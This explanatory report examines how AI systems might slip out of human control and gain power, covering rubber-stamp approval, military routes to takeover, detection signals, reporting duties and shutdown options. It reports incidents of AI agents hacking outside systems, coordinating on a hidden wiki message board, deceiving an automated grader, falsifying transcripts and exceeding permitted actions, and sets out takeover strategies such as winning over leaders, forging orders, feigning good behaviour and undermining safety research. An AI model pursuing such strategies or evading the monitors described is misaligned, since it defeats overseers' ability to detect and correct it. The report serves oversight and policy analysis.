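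A company can test whether the person who approves its AI's recommendations is exercising judgment by occasionally including, without warning, one that it knows to be bad. If she catches most of the bad recommendations, she is still exercising judgment, but if she approves nearly all of them, the AI is making the decisions. Her approval alone doesn't show that the company controls its AI. A low rate of refusals doesn't prove that she approves without thinking either, since the AI may simply be good at the job.

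Owners can also test whether they still set the firm's goals. They might order it to drop a profitable product or change suppliers against the AI's advice, then check the result using bank statements, a physical stock count and calls to suppliers, without relying on reports the AI wrote. If the firm changes course, the owners still set its goals, even if they couldn't explain individual purchase orders.

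A director who acts as a front for an AI is hard to distinguish from one who is merely lazy. Both always follow the AI's advice, and both may be unable to explain their decisions without consulting it. Investigators would learn more from how the firm spends its money. A lazy director's firm should still serve its owners, whereas a front's firm might keep buying servers that its owners never asked for and its business doesn't need.

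For whole economies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Increases in these measures could reflect either healthy automation or a loss of control. They would be much more worrying if firms tested their staff by planting bad recommendations and found that staff caught fewer of them each year.

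## Whether AI systems could gain control of armed forces

If a government discovered an AI running a company or a ministry, it could send in police or soldiers. This would work only if they still obeyed people and the AI controlled nothing that could defeat them. Many accounts of AI takeover therefore treat an AI gaining military power as the step after which people cannot reverse the outcome.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) quotes and then disputes a typical account of AI takeover. The paper is by Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, and the account is by Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Cotra imagines rogue agents gradually taking over the work of an AI company, including the development of its later models. By then, governments and armies may depend completely on such systems, "making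 it possible to seize hard power".

An AI might not need to control the whole army to take over. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize a country, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

### Whether economic control would be enough

Some accounts put the point of no return earlier. In a scenario paper for Britain's 2023 AI summit, described by Gizmodo, people realise what is happening only after a misaligned AI controls critical infrastructure, when it may be too difficult to stop. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also discusses infrastructure and urges readers to imagine events unfolding from the present with "no convenient miracles on behalf of humanity".

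This view has some historical support. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose technology and economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock created for commercial navigation, transformed naval warfare.

But the countries that gained from the chronometer also had navies. An AI that ran the power grid could make its own removal extremely damaging, but a government with loyal soldiers could accept the damage, occupy the power stations and restore what it could by hand. Economic control would protect the AI only if no government were willing to do that. If the AI also had hard power, a government could not remove it just by being willing to accept the damage.

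### Why armies might hand over control

Steckler writes that in the most common version of the military step, armed forces build AI-enabled drones and other systems, hand control of them to AI, and then lose them to the AI. He cites *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (Khursheed and Turner, 2026) as a summary of the field.

The usual explanation for why armed forces would hand control to AI is speed. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that war might eventually move faster than people can think. Each side would then have a reason to take people out of its decisions, fearing that the other already had. Scharre expects this to take decades. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras argue that armed forces should develop AI that makes lethal decisions independently.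 They argue that moral objections have rarely kept people from developing horrible weapons.

AI already helps choose military targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to an official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

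US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is far below 5,000, so the software's speed probably did not limit the bombing. Steckler adds that faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

The military's dependence on Claude became clearer when the government tried to end it. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company would not loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems in late October. Nothing suggests that Claude resisted. Large organisations often find it hard to replace software, and relying on a tool is different from obeying it. Still, the Pentagon might take even longer to drop a supplier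 it only suspects, given how long it has taken to drop one it publicly condemned.

The Pentagon has since authorised eight companies to provide AI on classified networks, partly to avoid depending on one supplier, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Using models from different developers should also make collusion harder, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident all came from one developer. But it also leaves each company less able to enforce its own limits on military use, according to the same analysis.

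Autonomous weapons have also reached the battlefield. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Russia sent a group of drones to Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine that their operators could not control at all. The drones' software guided them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

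The United States is reorganising its forces around such machines. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a planned command that would unite the military's drone efforts and start operating by 1 October 2027. A single command could speed up adoption considerably. Whether it also moves authority from people to AI depends on who may approve an attack.

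### What a human decision is worth

On 28 February or soon after, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Steckler puts the toll at more than 175 children and teachers. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

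None of these accounts involves an AI with aims of its own. If the officials are right about over-reliance, the strike is an example of passive loss of control, like the case of the furniture buyer who approves 200 orders a day. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?* (2026) reports that researchers at the think tank RAND have warned of the same tendency in the armed forces, where operators come to accept an AI's recommendations despite warning signs, until they are confirming decisions rather than making them. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

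An AI can also influence armed forces without controlling any weapons. CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had been sent to intercept a Chinese ship because of an AI-assisted intelligence report. They believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but the AI had made this up. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), a polemical essay that quotes CNN's report, adds that aircraft were apparently already in the air when people caught the mistake. The case shows that a false report can lead to crewed aircraft and ships being sent out, although people checked this one in time. An AI trying to deceive them would presumably have written something harder to check.

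Existing rules leave much of this undecided. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Steckler calls loose by design. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

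The same month, President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Even a binding treaty might miss the systems most relevant to a gradual takeover. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) complained that debate had centred on autonomous weapons while armies rushed to adopt AI that gathers intelligence and helps select targets. Requiring human involvement would not help either if an officer could approve whatever the system recommends. To keep people in control, the rules would have to give that officer time,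 independent information and permission to refuse.

### Steckler's three routes to hard power

Steckler does not think that recent break-ins by AI agents foreshadow a military takeover. He says one would require AIs to want it and to be able to defeat or deter armies, and people to be careless enough to give them the power. He distinguishes three routes to a takeover, which an AI could combine.

- **Taking existing arsenals.** The AI seizes equipment that armed forces already have, most likely drones and other systems that they have handed over to AI.
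- **Building new ones.** The AI makes its own weapons, in factories it builds or takes over, or by persuading people to make them.
- **Persuading forces to stand down.** The AI threatens, extorts or talks leaders into ordering their forces not to fight, and the forces comply. Alternatively, it controls something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to resist.

The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, along with thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is under guard, needs a crew and has no connection to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

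To become vulnerable, the military would have to replace much of this with technology that does not yet exist. Today's AI-enabled drones mostly have human pilots and use AI built for a few narrow tasks. People also have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. And armed forces replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used floppy disks from the 1970s in its nuclear command system until 2019.

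Steckler's Carnegie study attributes the slowness to eight kinds of barrier to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. In 2023, for instance, the Pentagon launched a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones. The study has the same author as the essay, so it isn't independent support. But Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, also sees little sign of a revolution in the Pentagon's office work.

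The study also helps assess the second route. Steckler quotes a drone manufacturer who says that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules limit Chinese components in weapons. If the Pentagon struggles to mass-produce drones with a budget of about $1 trillion, an AI would find it very hard to build an arsenal in secret. An AI that already ran a legitimate arms company would have a much better chance, because the company could order parts and hire workers openly and would only have to explain where the finished weapons went.

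Steckler concedes that AI systems could overcome any single obstacle, but argues that they are unlikely to overcome all of them. He also expects the physical obstacles to take a long time to overcome, and the world to become more alert to the risks in the meantime.

### Which obstacles would last

Several of Steckler's obstacles depend on peace. He expects a total war with a rival such as China to remove most political resistance, speed up the bureaucracy and eventually change military culture. Ukraine once took between one and two years to approve unmanned systems and can now do it in as little as two weeks. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* argues that AI has moved from research to combat at unprecedented speed, whereas earlier technologies spent years in trials.

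Governments can also remove protections in peacetime. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler wants the military to adopt AI faster but to strengthen testing and keep people accountable for the use of force. Faster adoption would weaken some of the obstacles he relies on in his essay, while stronger testing and accountability would preserve the ones that do most to stop an untrustworthy system from gaining authority.

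Slow procurement is a better defence against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one. The AIs in Karnofsky's story can wait, and armed forces do eventually adopt new technology, as they did when cavalry units replaced their horses with vehicles. Delay gives people more chances to notice a problem, but it helps only if they then restore human control.

Other obstacles seem likely to last longer. Steckler expects that even in a total war, batteries, rare earth minerals and basic chips would remain in short supply, and piloted drones would outnumber autonomous ones. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, although AI guidance was already cheap. Crewed ships and tanks can also stay in service for decades.

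The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia weaken Steckler's claim that drones still need pilots, but not his claim that they use narrow AI, which can recognise fuel canisters but cannot plan a coup. An OpenAI employee argues in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they resist jamming, which requires a model on board, and that a large general-purpose model is very poorly suited to this. A drone designed to fly without contact with its operator would also be out of reach of an AI elsewhere. More autonomous drones therefore would not necessarily give more power to an AI capable of planning a takeover.

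That kind of AI is more likely to appear in headquarters, where it could draft orders, assess intelligence and allocate supplies. The obstacles Steckler describes are also weakest there. He acknowledges that software alone is easier to build and spread than drones, and that targeting and decision support may be easier to automate than other military work. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Pentagon created more than 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with Canter's account unless many of the agents do very little, and it does not measure how much authority any of them has.

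Crews protect tanks and helicopters from direct seizure by an AI, but they are less protection against false orders. Many soldiers would obey a forged order that came through the usual system. However, a takeover has to last, and commanders would probably discover a deception on this scale once they met or telephoned one another. The AI's control would last much longer if commanders had come to trust it over their colleagues. The third route, persuasion, therefore seems the most plausible for a gradual takeover. It also lets the AI use crewed equipment instead of having to replace it.

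Analysts could better judge whether armed forces were moving in this direction by measuring what share of their fighting power works without crews, and how often officers in exercises reject a planted order or target that they should reject. A count of drones or agents would reveal little. If the share rose sharply while the rejection rate fell, Steckler's case would be much weaker.

### Smaller and less careful states

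Steckler's figures describe the world's most powerful military, and smaller forces have less to replace. A country that builds its forces around drones from the start has fewer crewed weapons and fewer officers whose careers depend on them. Military drones are spreading. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) reports that Colombia activated its first battalion of unmanned aircraft in October 2025, though nothing suggests that an AI commands it.

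An army can adopt new technology quickly without losing control of it. Ukraine tests its drones much less thoroughly than the United States does, but a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for drones because they are cheap and fail visibly. Adopting command software this way is riskier, because the results of bad advice can be mistaken for bad luck and the army may have no replacement for the software.

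An AI that gained control of a small country's forces would still face those of every other country. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that it would therefore hide behind human puppets, and that it would be most exposed to foreign attack while it was building its robots. Smaller states therefore increase the chance that an AI will gain an army somewhere much more than they increase the chance of a worldwide takeover.

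A small state with nuclear weapons could be an exception, because other countries might not dare to intervene. Such weapons are supposed to be used after a complex process involving many systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, although leaders may have only minutes to decide in some situations. In a dictatorship, an AI adviser might have to win over only the ruler and a few officers, none of whom would need to know it had aims of its own.

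## What signs people would see, and who would see them

Most of the earlier steps towards a takeover would be more visible to outsiders than an AI winning over a ruler and a few officers. In Karnofsky's story, the public learns of a bank robbery, a strange new political party and unexplained server purchases by companies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control, adds less dramatic signs, such as unusual procurement records and AIs that do far more than a task requires. Different people would see different signs, and each sign could have an ordinary cause.

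| Sign | Who could see it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's notes or internal activity suggest concealment | Its developer, or an outside evaluator | A false reading |
| AIs with unrelated tasks exchange messages | Whoever runs the computers they share | Authorised teamwork |
| Money disappears while an alarm is off | The bank, then its supervisor and the police | Human thieves and a careless employee |
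| Nobody can account for some computing power | The developer or a cloud provider | A forgotten project |
| A firm buys servers and factories for no clear purpose | Auditors, suppliers, journalists, foreign intelligence services | Commercial secrecy |
| Directors or officials cannot explain their decisions | Auditors, courts, legislators, journalists | Laziness, or software nobody understands |
| No officer can trace the source of an order or report | The armed forces, intelligence services | A clerical error or a hostile state |

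The developer knows best how its AI normally behaves but sees little of a customer's accounts or staff. An auditor can ask a director why the firm keeps buying servers, but usually can't read the AI's records without help from the developer or the firm. Intelligence services can watch foreign data centres and armies, but they mainly look for human adversaries.

### Why the signs might not add up

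Suppose five organizations each find a different sign that is twice as likely if an AI is secretly gaining power as if it isn't. If each initially put the chance of this at 1%, each would now put it at about 2% and probably turn to something more urgent. Someone who saw all five signs would double the odds five times, from 1:99 to 32:99, and put the chance at about 24%. This assumes that the signs are independent, but they might not be. For example, a wave of ordinary cybercrime could account for missing money, disabled alarms and unexplained computing bills all at once. Someone would have to see the signs together to consider whether they are independent, and Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines the relevant network, financial and administrative evidence.

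They also describe an incident at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided that the best solution was to delete and rebuild a live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. They think the agent worked as designed. An outage caused by an AI with hidden aims might look much the same to customers, and probably only a record of the agent's reasoning would show which kind it was.

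Such records don't always exist. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky warned that there could be a "Chernobyl for AI" that nobody recognises as one. Many business customers use AI on terms under which the developer deletes all conversations, so even a court couldn't obtain them. If something terrible then happened, it might look as though the customer had done it. Karnofsky compares this to the unresolved argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He accepts that companies have good reasons to want privacy, and suggests compromises such as storing conversations securely for a limited period, or giving extra usage to customers who agree to share data.

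An explanation can also come too late to be much use. By the time anyone in Karnofsky's story understands what an AI did, an improved successor has replaced it. Similarly, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI withdrew the main model, and the outside investigators could study only what it had left behind.

Wijk and colleagues also needed AI to read the records. Their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people could only spot-check, and made errors that the investigators think a competent human would mostly have avoided. Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, and they saw no sign of larger falsifications, though they could not rule them out. Investigators of a more capable group of AIs would have more material to read and less reason to trust the records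 or the AI reading them.

### An AI that behaves well and waits

Karnofsky also described a case in which people would notice almost nothing. He suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to "do absolutely nothing". It would be as helpful and honest as possible while people put it in charge of more and more, and it would act only once it was writing everyone's code and running everything. He said this puts people who worry about AI's aims in an "almost impossible position", because without any bad behaviour they are unlikely to have convincing evidence.

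As with the King Lear problem, a clean record can't test this claim, but people can check its other consequences. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that an AI that waits may be replaced by a newer model, and it can't be sure the newer model will share its aims. Karnofsky agreed. He had offered pure waiting as an ideal starting point, which would work well if nearly all AIs wanted the same thing and preferred one another to people. Otherwise the AI faces a deadline, and he expects it would try to make its successors more like itself or interfere with safety research. He therefore thinks people should watch the training of new AIs most closely. Signs of interference there would support the revised claim, and finding none in thorough checks over several generations of models would make it less plausible.

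Researchers can also look inside the AI for evidence that it is or isn't hiding an aim, as long as they know how often their method is wrong. They can estimate this by training some models to hide an aim and testing whether the method distinguishes them from ordinary models. To use invented figures, suppose it flags 60% of the models with a hidden aim and 5% of the others. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a new model was hiding an aim should raise this to about 57% if the method flags it, and lower it to about 4% if it doesn't. However, the method might do worse on a model that became deceptive by itself than on models trained to be deceptive.

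AIs would probably develop patience and skill gradually, so people should see impatient or clumsy AIs botch attempts to gain power before any AI becomes good at waiting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were impatient, but they were trying to pass a test, not gain power. Their behavior is evidence that those models were not following Karnofsky's strategy, but only weak evidence about other models. Supporters of the claim could answer that the AIs to worry about are the ones nobody has caught. That is possible, but people could say it about any AI at any time, so it can't justify more alarm about one model than about another.

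### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in the attack on the company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI still took nine days from the first breach to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs by then, starting with the messages that one team noticed in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down the internal service that hosted their message board. The security team opened an investigation the next day, blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, and rebuilt the service. But OpenAI says that the people leading the investigation did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The problem looked like an ordinary security issue, so they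 fixed it and let testing resume.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood its own role. Forlini reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. Its staff investigated and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

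California Attorney General Rob Bonta gives a different account in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026. He writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Perhaps he counts Hugging Face's public announcement as informing OpenAI. In either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack while it was happening.

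OpenAI has since started requiring AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company has also clarified which teams must respond to a warning and who may stop a test. That last change addresses the failure in July most directly, because one team had seen the message board but the information never reached the people who needed it.

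### What happened elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July and said it had stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The earliest breach dated from April. Silicon Canals reports that two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them in late July. Anthropic says none of these models deliberately tried to escape. They had instructions to complete a hacking exercise and wrongly treated real systems as part of it.

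Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when they ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. The agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker). An alarm that detects only escapes would have missed these actions. Bhushan stresses that the agents did not have to break out of anything, because they could already do more than they were allowed to do.

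Some incidents took months to become public. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, nearly 12 weeks later. In late September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts were crude and apparently failed, and Canada's government found no sign of a compromise. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

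OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that details of many such episodes, including an attack on a software repository, emerged within about two weeks in September. The publicity in July and August had given people more reason to look through old records, so the incidents may have happened further apart than the disclosures.

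The kind of observer who noticed first varied from case to case. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself before OpenAI understood its own role, whereas Anthropic knew about two breaches before the victims did. In Canada, a research lab raised the alarm but couldn't say for certain whose agents were involved.

### How many incidents OpenAI disclosed

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents by November, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had told the public about at most a third of them.

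These are a plaintiff's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remaining 50 or more were trivial. OpenAI had started to disclose more by then. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports that the company published in September under a new voluntary framework.

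Other counts differ widely. METR documented 44 incidents across the major developers in a report published in May. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies, and some come from tests in which people were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total.

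The totals differ mainly because people count different things. One person may count only agents that reached someone else's computers, while another counts every failed attempt to get around a restriction. Until developers agree on what to count and report how many runs they checked, a rising total could mean that AIs are behaving worse, that companies are using them more, or that people are looking harder.

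### Watching from outside

Bollinger and colleagues published their proposal on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began. They interviewed 14 experts and asked how much outsiders could detect using public information and the methods of cybersecurity analysts. They considered two kinds of threat. In the first, an AI escapes and acquires resources, which they thought would require abilities that AIs had not fully demonstrated. In the second, an institution lawfully deploys an AI that gradually exceeds its intended role, which requires no new abilities. They recommend prioritizing the second for now.

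Of the 12 traces listed, conversations that users publish are rated both easy to collect and valuable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents from such conversations. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are also easy to get but are less informative. The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact it whenever the agent reasons.

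Bollinger and colleagues say their three main methods don't need help from AI companies or intelligence agencies, which seems optimistic. They describe traffic monitoring as close to signals intelligence work, and acknowledge that the cloud companies with the best view are not the organisations now looking for dangerous AI. They also rate unexpected copying across servers as hard to detect unless regulators get access to private data.

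They also acknowledge that public information can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that outsiders see less when an AI runs on its owner's machines. They couldn't test their methods on a real case because they knew of no confirmed one. The incidents since then provide some material for such a test. Researchers could give analysts only the public traces available at the time, mixed with traces of ordinary cybercrime, and see whether the analysts identify the AI agents sooner than people did.

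Public registers of incidents are less useful for early warning, because they help people compare incidents but rarely reveal new ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development maintains one. Its entry on the summer's breakouts, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of events that the press had already covered.

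### Duties to report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

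SB 53 probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was injured and the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated grader. California is suing OpenAI under the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Even when SB 53 applies, the public may learn little, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

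The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has shorter deadlines. Developers that sign it agree to make a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is less clear what developers must report about an unreleased model.

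All these deadlines start when the developer finds out. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July, well within either limit. The damage had been done over the previous nine days, when OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report. Reporting duties would help more with incidents that a company has recognised and kept to itself, as OpenAI apparently did with the wiki. They would also help regulators connect cases at different companies, if the definitions include incidents that hurt nobody.

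In October 2026, three US agencies responsible for technical standards, cybersecurity and signals intelligence published ten practices for preparing for, detecting and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. The practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### Outside investigators

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR says that to do this properly, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had much less time and access.

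Even so, they saw far more than some other reviewers have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an internal Anthropic report from August using only the report itself. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions. A review on these terms can show only whether a company's reasoning follows from the facts it chose to present, so it can't reveal an incident that the company left out. METR expects better terms in future.

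An investigator with legal powers could obtain evidence that companies are reluctant to share. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records for the board, and it can demand documents. An AI equivalent could also help keep logs from being deleted. However, AI incidents may be harder to notice than plane crashes, and no one can investigate them until someone notices them.

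Verma (2026) focuses on this problem in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written in December for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. She argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. OpenAI's new monitoring partly addresses this, since it is meant to detect misconduct as well as prevent escapes. But it covers OpenAI's own research, and the later steps of a takeover would happen at banks, companies and ministries, where an AI has lawful access and nothing to escape from. Verma's argument would be much weaker if such organisations began to discover unauthorised actions by their own AIs within hours, without a tip from the developer or the victim.

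## Whether people could still turn the AI off

Even if a bank or ministry discovered within hours that its AI was acting without permission, someone would still have to stop it. The people in Karnofsky's story find out a great deal but still lose, because by the end nothing they can switch off would make a difference.

"Turning off" an AI can mean stopping one running system, withdrawing a model everywhere, or doing without AI in an economy that depends on it. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and doing one is poor evidence that people could do the others.

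### Who can stop what today

Whoever runs the computers can normally stop an AI system running on them. In July, OpenAI's staff shut down the runs in which agents had taken over parts of the company's research systems. Hugging Face could only lock the agents out, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. A business can also cut off the passwords and accounts its AI agents use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that does this for a single request, one agent or an entire company account.

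A powerful AI system runs across many machines, so it has no single off switch, but knowing when to shut it down is the harder problem. OpenAI wants to make shutdowns automatic in severe cases. An automatic shutdown still depends on detecting the problem, and Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 was patchy. Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. It caught eight of them every time and another 12 only some of the time, and it missed the remaining 20 every time.

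A developer can withdraw a model if nobody else has its weights, the numbers that training produces. OpenAI did this with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Once the weights have been published or stolen, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. For this reason, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to strengthen security for model weights.

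The Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 to control the hardware instead, using AI chips that work only with a valid licence. The licence issuer could then stop a model that nobody could recall. But the think tank says that today's versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to agree to build the technology into all the most advanced ones.

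Nobody has the power to switch off AI across a whole economy. The closest test is the Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude. That attempt was still causing problems eight months after the order, even though other suppliers were available.

### Winning by numbers

People who can switch off any one AI system might still fail to switch off hundreds of millions. Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes about AIs that are no smarter than people but would win by outnumbering them. He assumed that the AIs would coordinate against humanity and left the question of their motive for later.

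His arithmetic uses FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI that arrives around 2036. He assumed that training the first such system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more of themselves on the same chips, so Karnofsky thought that billions might follow. Because the copies wouldn't sleep, one running all year would work more than four times as many hours as a full-time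 employee.

The assumption about how much computing power the AI needs to run still looks reasonable. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment it writes, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each fragment and writes 100 fragments a second needs about 10^14 FLOP per second. Developers don't disclose the sizes of their best models, but 500 billion parameters would not be outlandish.

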